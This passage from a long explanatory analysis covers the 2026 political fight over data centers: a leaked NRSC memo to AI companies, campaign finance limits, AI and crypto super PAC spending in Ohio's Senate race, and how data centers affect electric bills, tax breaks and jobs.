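Other conservatives were more critical of the publicity theory. In *Data Centers Become a Midterm Liability as Trump Keeps Pushing Them*, Kyrylenko (2026) summarized Trump's view as the belief that the public did not understand how "great" data centers are (quotation marks in the original).

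Some Republican voters reached harsher conclusions. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Rena Schroeder, a 62-year-old Texan who cast her first presidential vote for Ronald Reagan, learned that part of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center project, was being built south of her property. She became convinced that industry lobbyists had corrupted her party. If the companies had followed the memo's advice and told her who benefits, they might have confirmed her suspicions.

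At least one Republican in Congress, Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan, adopted this language. He attacked "big tech billionaires" and introduced a bill to protect local control, according to Northeastern University. On 19 August, the day the memo leaked, he began airing an ad in which he said, "I stood up to my own party." He had campaigned with Mike Johnson the day before. His Democratic opponent, William Lawrence, told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the ad was "outrageous" and that voters would not accept half measures. Barrett was defending a competitive seat, so it is hard to know whether he was sincere, but he had evidently decided that his voters wanted him to keep his distance from the companies, however they presented themselves.

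### Too late to be charming

The pollster Adam Carlson objected instead to the companies' timing. On the day of the leak, he wrote that their "charm offensives" would have been "more effective if they did them proactively", before a local backlash he called very predictable. He added that "they got greedy" and that it was "probably too late". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted the post.

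Carlson seems to have thought that charm could have worked, which is hard to reconcile with the progressives' argument. If the dispute is about real costs, earlier advertising would only have delayed the backlash. Timing could still matter, because voters had been evenly split a year earlier, and people who have barely thought about a subject are easier to persuade than people who are already angry. A promise to pay for a new substation also sounds like an offer if the company makes it before applying for permits, but after six months of protests it sounds like a concession, and residents may reasonably wonder what else they could get.

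Greed may not fully explain the delay. A company cannot seek support from a project's neighbors while it is keeping the project secret under a nondisclosure agreement. But the companies chose that secrecy, and as a result they first spoke to many towns after a dispute had already begun.

Carlson offered no data. The best support for him came from people in the industry, who privately admitted to Axios that they could not find a message to "shift opinion fast enough" before the midterms. They had no reason to exaggerate the difficulty. But they were talking only about the 11 weeks before November, and opinion might still change after that. That possibility meant little to Husted, but it mattered a great deal to companies planning to run data centers for decades.

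### Did the memo also recommend a policy?

Defenders of the memo could reply that the critics overlooked part of it. The committee also praised a policy from its poll question, which combined local votes with data centers paying for their own utilities. Downs called this "an important insight to politicians" who want to represent the will of the people. The Washington Examiner took it as advice about where Republicans had a stronger position. On this reading, the NRSC knew that voters wanted better terms and not just better advertisements.

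The reply is a fair answer to anyone who claims that the committee thought only about image, but it does much less to answer the complaint about what the committee wanted from the companies. The policy describes a candidate, while the companies had to fix "how Ohioans see them". The NRSC did not ask a company in any of the published passages to accept a town's vote, pay for a power line or drop an unwanted project, so a company could have done everything in those passages and still built over the objections of everyone nearby.

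Another problem is that the policy covers utilities but not taxes, even though Brown's ads attacked the tax breaks. By late July Husted wanted Ohio to stop awarding the exemption, so the committee's preferred position was easier on the companies than its own candidate's. Innovation Ohio and Horowitz, who would agree on very little, were both angry about the tax breaks.

In the following weeks, other Republicans put more emphasis on the terms for building data centers. Trump's pollster, Tony Fabrizio, told candidates in mid-September to emphasize putting conditions on development, according to Isenstadt (2026) in *Scoop*. The White House told Mitchell that the president was already "requiring" data centers to pay for their own power and water, although the pledge to do so was voluntary.

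Supporters' best example was Quincy, Washington, a town of 8,500 where the terms had been good for years. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to Trump who leads a pro-AI group called the Innovation Council, said data centers there had paid for their own power and covered 57% of property taxes. He said this had helped the town build a hospital, a high school and a library, while the poverty rate fell from 29% to 6%. He did not show that data centers caused the whole fall in poverty, and a few large buildings make much more difference to a town of 8,500 than to a suburb of Columbus. His council also promoted a project in Pennsylvania that was offering residents checks for $10,000. Both examples make good advertising only because they involve real benefits for residents, which is close to what the critics had been saying.

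### Climate Power's memo to Democrats

On 25 August, a week after the date on the NRSC memo, Climate Power sent Democrats its own memo on how to exploit the issue. The group supports Democrats and works on communications about climate politics. Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* reports that the memo went to the Democratic National Committee, the party's Senate, House and governors' committees, and possible 2028 presidential candidates. Jesse Lee, a senior adviser to the group, described those candidates as "pretty much everybody that has been in the conversation".

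Its main message was that Trump and the Republicans had given data centers "a blank check" to raise bills, poison the air and drain the water. It offered Democrats three principles to unite around. Set beside the position that the NRSC had tested, they look surprisingly familiar:

| | The NRSC's favored Republican | Climate Power's advice to Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Data centers pay for their power, water and other utilities | Technology companies pay their own way |
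| Local control | Companies build only where residents approve in a vote | Communities get a "real say" and information about water and energy use |
| Source of power | Not mentioned | Clean energy |
| Stopping construction | Against a permanent halt | Open to debate |

The NRSC's version is stronger on local control because a vote binds the company, while residents who have a real say can still lose the argument. The clearest difference is clean energy, which was Climate Power's cause long before data centers became unpopular. The group was already advising candidates in July to talk about pollution from the centers, according to Axios' *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line* (2026).

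Climate Power's *Trump's Empty “Pledges” on Data Centers Won’t Lower Costs for America’s Families* cited a survey the group had done with the firm Blue Rose Research, which showed that voters supported local data centers only if clean energy powered them. The NRSC had also found overwhelming support for its own side's policy. Both results warrant about equal caution, since each favored the position of the group that reported it.

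Lee's answer to the overlap was that Republican candidates' promises didn't matter, because Trump "owns the party's position". If they kept Congress, he said, they would be an "army for data centers". He had a point about Trump's influence, but the argument is convenient for Democrats because it applies to any Republican, even one who changes his mind. It also leaves out Democrats such as Josh Shapiro who had courted the industry.

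Climate Power left open whether Democrats should support "real, enforced guardrails" or a temporary moratorium on construction. With guardrails, a company can build immediately if it meets the conditions. A moratorium stops even projects that would meet those conditions, but it gives officials time to write the rules.

Democrats had been arguing about data centers since at least the spring. In *Democratic governors chafe as calls grow louder to reject data centers*, Tamborrino, Marshall and colleagues (2026) described moderate governors who were setting new rules for the centers and facing criticism from their own party for backing them at all. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the division to some trade unions' support for the centers and to an industry that had spent millions attacking its political opponents. A moratorium immediately takes work away from those unions' members,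 which rules might not do.

Even Democrats who wanted a moratorium disagreed about its length. Hochul's was for up to a year, and progressives in New York wanted a longer one. Others in the party would have allowed construction to resume only once AI was safe, which could take far longer than addressing electric bills. In Ohio, Amy Acton's conditional moratorium would require data centers to cover all of their utility costs, operate openly, meet the state's environmental standards and use only union labor for construction.

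## Was the memo a request for campaign money?

Several journalists who read the leaked memo concluded that the NRSC wanted money. The New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, called the memo a "desperate plea" for a "well-heeled industry" to pay for advertising. Signal Ohio, which had its own copy, said the committee seemed to want technology companies to "start putting up cash". Gizmodo suggested that the companies also had to support Republicans.

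The committee told the companies to explain who benefits and who pays, which is close to asking them to pay for ads about data centers. It is not close to asking them to pay for ads about Husted or donate to the NRSC. A donation seems the least likely request, because the committee also told the companies that no party committee could repair their reputation, which would be a strange thing to write while raising money for one.

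### The "bat signal"

Katie Harbath, who used to work at the NRSC, thought the committee was trying to reach super PACs and similar groups. In a Substack post quoted by Gizmodo, she called the memo "a bat signal to outside groups" and wrote that she had never seen anything like it. Her time at the committee gives her opinion some weight, but the sign she called clearest was an unnamed Republican operative's complaint to Axios about party groups.

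The operative, pointing to the NRSC, said the groups should "stop trying to shake down these tech companies" and spend what they had already raised from them on the elections, asking, "What are they waiting for?" If this is true, the committee had been asking people in the industry for money for months, and another request in August would be no surprise, but that doesn't show that the memo was one. The operative gave no amounts and was plainly angry with the committee. The groups may also have been saving any unspent money for the fall, when campaigns do most of their advertising.

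Brown's campaign manager, speaking to Downs, accused Husted of begging corporate friends for a rescue. The accusation adds little, because the NRSC wrote the memo and nobody has shown that Husted had a part in it.

Two details in the memo are better evidence that it was a request for campaign money. The committee told the companies how many rating points Brown had bought, and which kind of Republican candidate voters preferred to which kind of Democrat. A company planning ads about its own data centers has little use for either fact, but a super PAC planning ads for Husted could use them to decide how much airtime to buy and which position to credit him with. Still, the committee may simply have wanted to alarm the companies and show them that paying their own way was popular. It did not respond when WCPO asked about the memo.

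### What a company may pay for

Federal law bars a company from giving its own money to a candidate or a party, and limits how much the NRSC can take from the company's executives and its PAC. Brown had spent at most $5.3 million on data center ads by the end of August. To match $5.3 million, about 120 executives would each have had to give the NRSC the yearly maximum of $44,300.

Companies can spend much more outside the party. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that corporations have a First Amendment right to unlimited spending on elections, as OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) recounts. A federal appeals court soon applied the same reasoning to donations to independent groups, which made super PACs possible. Companies with federal contracts cannot legally give to super PACs, which may be one reason so much technology money in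 politics comes from founders and investors personally.

The NRSC also faced limits on what it could request. Since 2002 national party committees have not been allowed to ask for money that they could not legally accept themselves, even on behalf of another group. The committee therefore could not ask an AI company for a large corporate check to a super PAC. In outline, the options were these:

| What the company pays for | May it use its own money? | Limit | Could the NRSC ask for it? |
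|---|---|---|---|
| A donation to the NRSC | No, only its executives or its PAC can give | $44,300 a year per person, $15,000 per PAC | Yes |
| A donation to a super PAC supporting Husted | Yes, unless it is a federal contractor | None | Not for corporate money |
| Its own ads in Ohio naming Husted or Brown | Yes, if it acts independently | None | No |
| Its own ads about data centers, naming no candidate or party | Yes | None | Yes |

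The memo's wording best fits a request for ads about data centers, which were also the only unlimited corporate help the committee could openly request. The wording is therefore poor evidence of motive, because the committee would have asked for such ads whether it cared only about the industry's image or wanted as much help for Husted as its lawyers would let it request.

### The Supreme Court's ruling in June

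The Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 in *NRSC v. FEC* to lift the caps on coordinated party spending, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court strikes down campaign finance restrictions* (2026). Parties could already spend unlimited amounts on ads they planned without their candidates. But when the Court agreed to hear the case, Tim Scott and his counterpart at the House Republicans' committee called coordinated spending "a critical part of winning campaigns" in a statement the NRSC published.

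Congress had capped coordinated spending partly because a donor might use a party to get around the limit on donations to a candidate. The donor could write the party a much larger check, and the party could then spend the money as the candidate wished. The Court accepted that argument in 2001 but overruled that decision in 2026. It held that the government may limit campaign money only to prevent an exchange of money for official action, or the appearance of one. According to the FEC's summary, preventing influence over a politician is no longer a good enough reason.

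The majority thought two other rules already dealt with the problem. Parties and candidates must disclose their donors and spending, and a gift to a party that the donor earmarks for a particular candidate counts toward the lower limit on gifts to that candidate. An AI executive therefore could not give the NRSC $44,300 and tell it to spend the money on Husted. But if the executive gave the money without instructions, the NRSC could spend it all on ads it had written with Husted's staff.

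The Court's ruling made the NRSC's own money more useful, but it did not change the rules for companies or give the committee a way to use an AI company's money. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says that the limits on corporate PACs and individual donors stayed the same, as did companies' ability to fund outside groups. Conventus Law (2026) expected parties to become more attractive to donors, but super PACs and political nonprofits to remain popular.

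### When an outside ad counts as coordinated

The ruling covers parties and their own candidates. For everyone else, the FEC applies a test with three parts, and an ad counts as coordinated only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone other than the candidate or the party pays for it.
2. It has certain content. Urging people to vote for or against a candidate is enough at any time. In a Senate race, so is naming a candidate in an ad that runs in the state during the last 90 days, which in Ohio began on 5 August.
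3. The candidate or party asked for the ad, helped to plan it or discussed its own strategy with the people who made it.

A coordinated ad is legally a contribution, so a company may not pay for one. Suppose an AI company planned to run an ad in Columbus in September about paying for its own power. If the ad named no politician, the company could generally discuss it with the NRSC. If the company added a line thanking Senator Husted for his bill, it could no longer lawfully run the ad at the committee's request, even though the ad doesn't mention voting. It could still run the ad with that line if it had come up with the ad on its own.

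Campaigns get around this by publishing what they want outside groups to do. The FEC is concerned with requests to a select audience, not to the public at large, and outside groups can find the public requests in the news. Election Law Blog describes an earlier Senate race in which an aide to Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, complained in a memo that the campaign could not coordinate with its allies, then laid out the campaign's plans for them to read. Before that, campaigns had hinted at their advertising plans through the press and posted minutes of silent video of the candidate, which an outside group could edit into an ad.

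The NRSC's memo fits this practice less well than Harbath suggested. Tillis's aide was writing for allies who wanted to elect Tillis, while the NRSC wrote privately to companies, some of which had no particular interest in who represented Ohio. Her reading is most plausible if the committee meant the memo to leak. At least four news organizations obtained it, so someone may have wanted it to become public, but that could have been a recipient or a Republican with a grudge against the committee.

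Early coverage by Axios, Signal Ohio and Downs mentions no complaint to the FEC about the memo. The FEC keeps complaints confidential until it closes a case, so someone may still have filed one, although groups that file complaints usually announce them. A complaint would have been weak unless a company had later paid for an ad naming one of the candidates.

The New York Times' description is probably the most accurate. The committee wanted the industry to spend heavily on advertising and expected the ads to help Husted, so the request was political even if no company ever gave to a campaign.

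### What the AI groups did with their money

The industry could afford to contribute. According to Gizmodo, its best-known political group, Leading the Future, had raised at least $140 million by August. Signal Ohio put the sum for federal elections at $75 million, possibly because it counted one committee rather than the whole network. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. The group wants light regulation of AI under a single national law.

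The rival network, Public First, wants stricter safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, reportedly had $100 million, including $40 million from the AI company Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), that money was no use to Husted because Anthropic had stipulated that it could not be spent on elections.

The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries in the spring, including $21.3 million for or against one House candidate in New York. They then grew much more cautious. Sledge analyzed election filings and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million, according to a summary of Sledge's analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). In a matter unrelated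 to the memo, a watchdog accused the group of breaking disclosure rules by routing more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations.

The AI super PACs spent more in South Carolina than in any other competitive general election race. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million there on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Any spending by the AI super PACs on Husted must therefore have been less than $4.8 million, in a race with more than $500 million of advertising. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

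Campaign finance experts and people who follow the industry told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. This explanation is convincing in Husted's case, because Brown's campaign had already told voters that corporate friends were coming to bail Husted out, and a large, publicly disclosed sum from AI investors would have supported that claim. The groups may also have preferred likely winners, who would be in office to remember the help. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

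The industry came closer to doing what the committee literally asked. On 31 August, 12 days after the leak, Leading the Future's nonprofit partner, Build American AI, announced a campaign for data centers that would start in Ohio, Kansas and Wisconsin. It had about $50 million in cash and was focusing on issues rather than races for the time being, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It also planned a new super PAC, Building the Future, to support state and federal candidates. In *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, Moore (2026) calls Build American AI a "dark money" group, meaning it can spend on politics without naming its donors.

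The timing suggests a response to the memo, but there is no direct evidence of one. On the day of the leak, Axios reported that technology companies were already rushing to put together media campaigns. The two groups had also divided the work at least ten months earlier, when Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explained that Leading the Future would spend on election races and Build American AI on issue ads.

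It is hard to say how much of the $50 million reached Ohio. A nonprofit does not have to tell the FEC about an ad that names no candidate, so most of such a campaign would not appear in election filings. Tracking firms such as AdImpact can count the television ads, but the AdImpact figures in NPR's early September story, published in MPR News, came too early to include the campaign.

### Musk's money went to Texas

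Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds data centers, seemed at first to have given the NRSC what it needed. Associated Press' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) reports that he spent more than $276 million on the midterms from July. That included $158 million for the Senate Leadership Fund, the super PAC that was defending Husted.

Musk gave the fund the $158 million in two payments, $75 million on 9 September and $83 million on 23 September, and the fund passed each one in full the next day to a group supporting Ken Paxton in Texas. ABC News' *How Elon Musk is bankrolling GOP’s hopes in Texas Senate race* (2026) traced the transfers in election filings. The transfers may have helped Husted indirectly, because the fund could support Paxton without taking money from Ohio and other close races. But reports that Musk would spend at least $100 million had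 appeared in July, before the memo was written.

### The technology money that did reach Husted

Husted did benefit from heavy spending by a technology industry, but it was cryptocurrency, not AI. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate. Most of it came late. Defend American Jobs, part of the Fairshake network of crypto super PACs, spent more than $55 million between 21 September and 26 October, according to a count by Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Crypto PACs pour more than $60 million into Ohio Senate race*, 2026).

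The crypto industry had reasons to focus on Ohio without prompting from the NRSC. Brown had wanted tighter oversight of crypto companies when he was the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and Husted had co-sponsored two bills the industry supported. Fairshake had also spent heavily against Brown in 2024 and taken credit for his defeat.

By late October, outside groups had reported spending about $245 million supporting Husted or opposing Brown, and about $151 million to help Brown, according to the totals in Semblen's *Ohio Senate 2026 ads* (2026). The Senate Leadership Fund's PAC alone had spent $80.9 million against Brown. Only Husted's own campaign was short of money, having raised $19.9 million to Brown's $68.4 million. This put Husted at a greater disadvantage than the figures suggest, because in the last 60 days before the election television stations must sell candidates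 airtime at their lowest rate but can charge super PACs as much as they will pay.

The crypto groups' two largest airtime purchases for Husted cost $11.3 million and $10.2 million. Americans for Financial Reform described one as a tribute to his life story and the other as an attack on Brown's votes on the gas tax, the IRS and Social Security. By that description, none of this $21.5 million in advertising responded to Brown on data centers.

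## What data centers do to electric bills, taxes and jobs in Ohio

Ads for Sherrod Brown accused Jon Husted of giving companies more than $2.5 billion in "out of control tax breaks" and of raising electric bills by thousands of dollars, according to MPR News.

### Why a data center in Virginia can raise a bill in Ohio

PJM Interconnection runs the power grid for Ohio, the District of Columbia and all or part of 12 other states. On the hottest afternoons of the year it needs far more power plants than on an average day, and it pays their owners to be available for those hours. This payment is the capacity price. PJM sets it in an auction, normally three years ahead, in roughly these steps:

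1. PJM forecasts peak demand, including demand from data centers that do not exist yet but could open in time.
2. Owners of power plants offer capacity, each at their own price.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough, and pays every accepted plant the price of the most expensive one.
4. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pass the cost on to their customers.

A new data center in Virginia can therefore raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys, including capacity from decades-old plants. When it does, families in Cleveland pay more, as do the data center's neighbors.

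PJM (2026) announced on 14 July that its auction for the year starting in June 2028 set a price of $325 per megawatt per day, the maximum allowed under a cap worked out with the region's governors. The charges came to $16.4 billion, and PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short of the supply it wants for reliability. High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, but new plants and upgrades supplied only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts PJM bought.

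Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, blames data centers for much of the cost. Its president, Joseph Bowring, attributed $6.3 billion of the July charges, or 38%, to them. He put their share over the last four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46%, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

Most of this money is for data centers that companies have not yet built. Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the December 2025 auction's cost to data centers, including $6.2 billion for future ones. If many of those projects never open, Ohioans will have paid to prepare for demand that never came. The monitor also estimated that the auction would have cost $9.9 billion more without the price cap.

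To see what this means for one household, suppose a family uses 3 kilowatts when the grid reaches its peak, about as much as a central air conditioner draws:

- $325 per megawatt per day is 32.5 cents per kilowatt per day.
- Three kilowatts cost about 98 cents a day, or $30 a month.
- 38% of $30 is about $11 a month.

The $11 is a rough figure. It leaves out the reserves PJM buys beyond expected demand, and it assumes the family's supplier pays the auction price, although some suppliers have contracts at other prices. The average Ohio household's bill was $155.65 in June 2026, according to *Sherrod Brown blames HB 6 for electric bill spike*, a PolitiFact fact check (Abernethy, 2026). Data centers' part of the capacity price would add about 7% to that. Most people would notice an extra $11 a month, but it is far less than thousands of dollars.

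In June 2025, when a new PJM pricing year began, the supply part of many Ohioans' electric bills rose by 10% to 35%, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). The counsel is the state's official advocate for residential utility customers. Supply makes up about half of a typical bill, so the whole bill rose by roughly 5% to 17%.

### Is PJM itself to blame?

Robert Boswall and four colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry's power supply, blame the grid operator, PJM, more than the data centers. In *Full of Cold Air* (2026), they estimate that errors in PJM's planning model cost its customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They spent six months reconstructing the model, which outsiders had not been able to inspect.

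They may be right about the model, but that would not rule out data centers as a cause of higher bills. If PJM misjudges how much capacity it needs and the price is already too high as a result, a surge in demand raises it further, and both add to the bill. Their $12 billion is also well under half of the $29.4 billion that the monitor attributes to data centers, though the two figures cover somewhat different periods.

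Fuel costs contributed too. PJM relies heavily on gas plants, and the war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made natural gas unusually expensive in 2026. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's total wholesale power costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that the monitor had analyzed by August, and that data center load made up 9% of the total. That share is about $5.1 billion, which would explain only a little more than a quarter of the increase even if all of it was new.

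### New lines, and when a big customer lowers everyone's price

Data centers also need power lines and substations, and utilities have historically spread the cost of new transmission lines across all their customers. Ohio utilities have asked state regulators for higher rates, partly because of data center growth. Molly Bryden, a researcher at the liberal think tank Policy Matters Ohio, told Abernethy that some approved rate cases may add another $10 a month to bills in the coming years.

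But a large new customer can also make electricity cheaper for others. Poles and wires cost much the same however much power flows through them, so when a utility sells more power, each customer can pay a smaller share. Take an imaginary utility that spends $1 billion a year on its lines and sells 20 million megawatt-hours:

| | Yearly cost of lines | Power sold (megawatt-hours) | Cost per megawatt-hour |
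|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1 billion | 20 million | $50 |
| Data center uses spare room on existing lines | $1 billion | 25 million | $40 |
| Data center needs $400 million a year of new lines | $1.4 billion | 25 million | $56 |

Other customers gain if the new lines cost less than $250 million a year and lose if they cost more, unless the data center pays the difference. A data center has an advantage here because it runs day and night and so uses the lines more fully than homes do. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, made this point to Ohio lawmakers in June. Czerniawski (2026) also wrote that prices had not risen most in the areas with many data centers, and he blamed bad state energy policies for the steepest increases. He gave no figures for either claim.

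The helpful effect was more plausible in Ohio when Husted welcomed Google in 2019, because electricity demand was still nearly flat and one more customer was less likely to require new plants and lines. By 2026, PJM was short of capacity across its whole region for the second auction in a row, which had never happened before. A data center that draws power from the grid during a shortage raises the price of capacity for everyone, even if it also helps pay for the wires.

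### AEP Ohio's special tariff

In 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved special terms for AEP Ohio's data center customers that already dealt fairly well with the cost of power lines in the Columbus area. The commission acted because AEP Ohio had to build a great deal of new transmission for data centers, and other customers might have had to pay for lines that the centers barely used.

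The tariff covers new data centers larger than 25 megawatts and existing ones that expand by more than that. According to the law firm Vorys, a company has up to four years to build up its demand, followed by a contract of at least eight years. Each month it must pay for up to 85% of the capacity it reserved, compared with 65% under the earlier terms. If it reserves 100 megawatts and uses 30, it may still have to pay for 85. Companies with weaker credit or too little cash must also put up more collateral.

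Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fought the settlement. Under the terms they wanted instead, households would have paid a larger part of the costs, according to a fact sheet from the Ohio Consumers' Counsel. The counsel was not neutral, since it had signed the settlement, but suppliers to Ohio's municipal utilities and rural cooperatives also warned regulators of "significant transmission cost shifting risks", the American Public Power Association reported. In March 2026 the same four companies signed Trump's pledge to protect ratepayers. Ohioans who knew about the earlier dispute had reason to doubt that promise.

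The tariff exempts older data centers that do not expand much, and it applies only in AEP Ohio's territory, which has about 1.5 million customers, as Utility Dive noted. PUCO later ordered data centers that return to AEP Ohio's default electricity supply to pay the full cost of the power bought for them. That keeps expensive late purchases off other customers' bills, but neither the tariff nor the order can stop data centers from raising the capacity price across PJM.

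Bowring thinks only a separate auction would do that. Under his proposal, data centers would contract for their own power plants. PJM would buy capacity for those that could not, separately from other customers' capacity and under 15-year contracts. He said the companies cannot keep the White House pledge in PJM without such a change. A company that intended to pay its own way could still raise other customers' bills.

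PJM instead planned a one-time "backstop" auction to cover the shortfall, and it told federal regulators that the plan would succeed only if states protected their retail customers, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*. Ohio had not done so. A bill to put data centers in their own statewide rate class died in June after House members objected to extending the industry's sales tax exemption in the same bill. On 24 June, Ohio House Democrats (2026) asked Governor Mike DeWine to act through the utility commission instead, warning that all Ohioans would otherwise pay for the extra power.

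In November the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its regular December auction until it removed data centers from the demand forecast. They warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

### Did bills rise by "thousands of dollars"?

The average Ohio household was paying about $1,070 a year for electricity in October 2019 and about $1,868 a year in June 2026. That is an increase of roughly $800 a year from all causes, so the ad was wrong if it meant yearly bills.

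A more generous reading of "thousands of dollars" counts the total increase over those years. If bills rose steadily, the average household paid about $2,700 more than it would have at the 2019 price, but that includes the effects of the wars, the price of gas and general inflation. At $11 a month for capacity and $10 for lines, data centers would take almost eight years to cost a household $2,000.

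Brown had also blamed much the same increase on House Bill 6, a 2019 power plant bailout that Husted had supported. On 1 July, days before his first data center ad, he posted that bills had risen $663 a year since Ohio passed the law. The utility FirstEnergy had paid bribes to get it passed, though prosecutors have not charged Husted. PolitiFact rated Brown's claim half true because other causes, including data centers, mattered more. Brown could fairly blame the law and data centers for part of the increase each, but not either one for all of it.

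### The sales tax exemption and the $2.5 billion

A company that spends at least $100 million on a data center in Ohio can be exempt from some or all of the state's 5.75% sales tax on qualifying purchases for up to 15 years, according to CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*. The largest companies get longer terms. A full exemption on $1 billion of servers and cooling equipment saves a company $57.5 million. The exemption has no overall cap, and a company that replaces its servers every couple of years saves again each time.

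The exemption cost the state $4.4 million in 2016. The state forecast a cost of $136 million for 2025, but the actual cost was nearly $1.6 billion. Ohio's tax department said it could not publish the actual cost before 2024 because so few companies claimed the exemption that the figures would have revealed confidential tax information. Lawmakers were therefore writing budgets with a forecast that was far too low.

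The $2.5 billion figure in the ads from Brown's supporters comes from a 2025 study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which supports the data center industry. The study found that data centers received that much in state and local tax breaks from 2017 to 2024, according to Signal Ohio's *Data centers have claimed $2.5 billion in tax breaks since 2017*. The total includes the sales tax exemption, state credits for creating jobs, and local property tax reductions. Adding only the state's sales tax losses for 2025 brings it to more than $4 billion, so the figure was too low by the time the ads ran.

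They were less accurate about who gave the money away. Local governments granted the property tax breaks, and some of the total dates from before Husted became lieutenant governor in 2019. Brown overstated Husted's role when he told an interviewer that Husted had pushed the legislature into granting the full $2.5 billion. In his defense, Husted told Spectrum News that he had always tried to hold the companies accountable by making them pay local property taxes, but local governments in Ohio usually waive 75% of those taxes for 15 to 30 years.

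Ohio had committed $2.3 billion in sales tax exemptions to 18 companies by May 2026, including $600 million each to affiliates of Amazon, Google and Meta, according to Signal Ohio's *Ohio committed at least 2.3 billion dollars in sales tax breaks*. Some of these commitments run until 2058. The exemption cost $2.1 billion in 2024 and 2025 alone, so the final cost will almost certainly be much higher than $2.3 billion, as state officials acknowledged it could be.

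DeWine had vetoed a repeal of the exemption the year before. On 27 May 2026 he told the Ohio Tax Credit Authority to stop considering new requests while a legislative committee studied data centers (Office of Ohio Governor Mike DeWine, 2026). He allowed one more, for the data center company Cologix, and in August he said the pause would last until he left office. Bloomberg Tax's *Ohio Governor Directs Pause on New Data Center Sales, Use Tax Exemptions* (2026) explains that the pause does not prohibit data centers or cancel exemptions the state has already approved. In November it was still unclear whether lawmakers would pass permanent rules, according to The Highland County Press' *Will Ohio lawmakers pass data center legislation during lame duck?*.

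### Did Ohio get its money back?

*Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* (Levy, 2026) reported that DeWine defended the exemption by pointing to about $37 billion of data center investment in 2024 and 2025. A 5.75% tax on about $37 billion of purchases would have raised the $2.1 billion that Ohio gave up, so the state may have calculated its investment figure from the exempted purchases. If so, much of the $37 billion went to companies that made servers and chips, often far from Ohio.

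The Chamber's researchers credited data centers with more than $1 billion in state and local tax revenue in 2024, but only $260 million came directly from the industry, according to WYSU (2025). The rest came from suppliers and from businesses where workers spend their wages. That year, the state and local governments gave up about $722 million in sales tax, nearly three times the direct revenue.

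Supporters answer that without the exemption, the data centers would have gone elsewhere, and 38 states do offer some kind of sales tax break. The Chamber's study estimated that repeal would cut investment by 35% and reduce tax revenue by $500 million by 2030. By that estimate, 65% of the investment would have come anyway. At the 2025 level of purchases, a sales tax on that 65% would raise about $1 billion in a single year. The study was published before the state revealed the exemption's 2025 cost, so it probably underestimated what Ohio would gain from repeal.

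The research group Scioto Analysis surveyed 14 economists, and ten agreed that the tax breaks were an inefficient way to create jobs in Ohio, according to the Times Leader's *Ohio economists believe taxpayer subsidized data centers a bad idea* (2026). The panel was small, but the tax figures suggest the same conclusion.

### Jobs before and after construction

The two main counts of data center jobs in Ohio roughly agree about construction and disagree widely about permanent work. Both are for 2024:

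| | Temporary jobs | Permanent jobs | Tax breaks from 2017 to 2024 per permanent job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Chamber of Commerce study | 19,400 | 17,300 | about $145,000 |
| University of Virginia's Cooper Center | 22,300 | 4,500 | about $556,000 |

The Cooper Center's figures come from WYSU (2026), where one of the center's researchers acknowledged that they were lower than those in other studies. He said a data center might need only one worker for an area the size of a Walmart.

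Companies' job promises fit the lower count better. The Chamber's study counted 179 data centers in Ohio, so its total implies about 97 permanent workers at each, while the Cooper Center's implies about 25. Amazon promised the state 1,058 jobs in return for its tax exemption, but it also has a large retail business. The other facilities promised an average of about 30 each. Signal Akron's *Ohio approves last data center exemption before moratorium* reported that Cologix promised 90 by 2035, with average pay of about $111,000. These are good jobs, but there are few of them relative to the tax revenue Ohio gives up.

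Opponents of data centers usually give construction jobs too little credit. Each site employs builders for only a few years, but an electrician who moves from site to site can have steady work for as long as companies keep building. That is why DeWine's pause upset the Columbus trades council. The benefit is spread among tradespeople across the region, though, and little of it reaches the town beside a finished data center.

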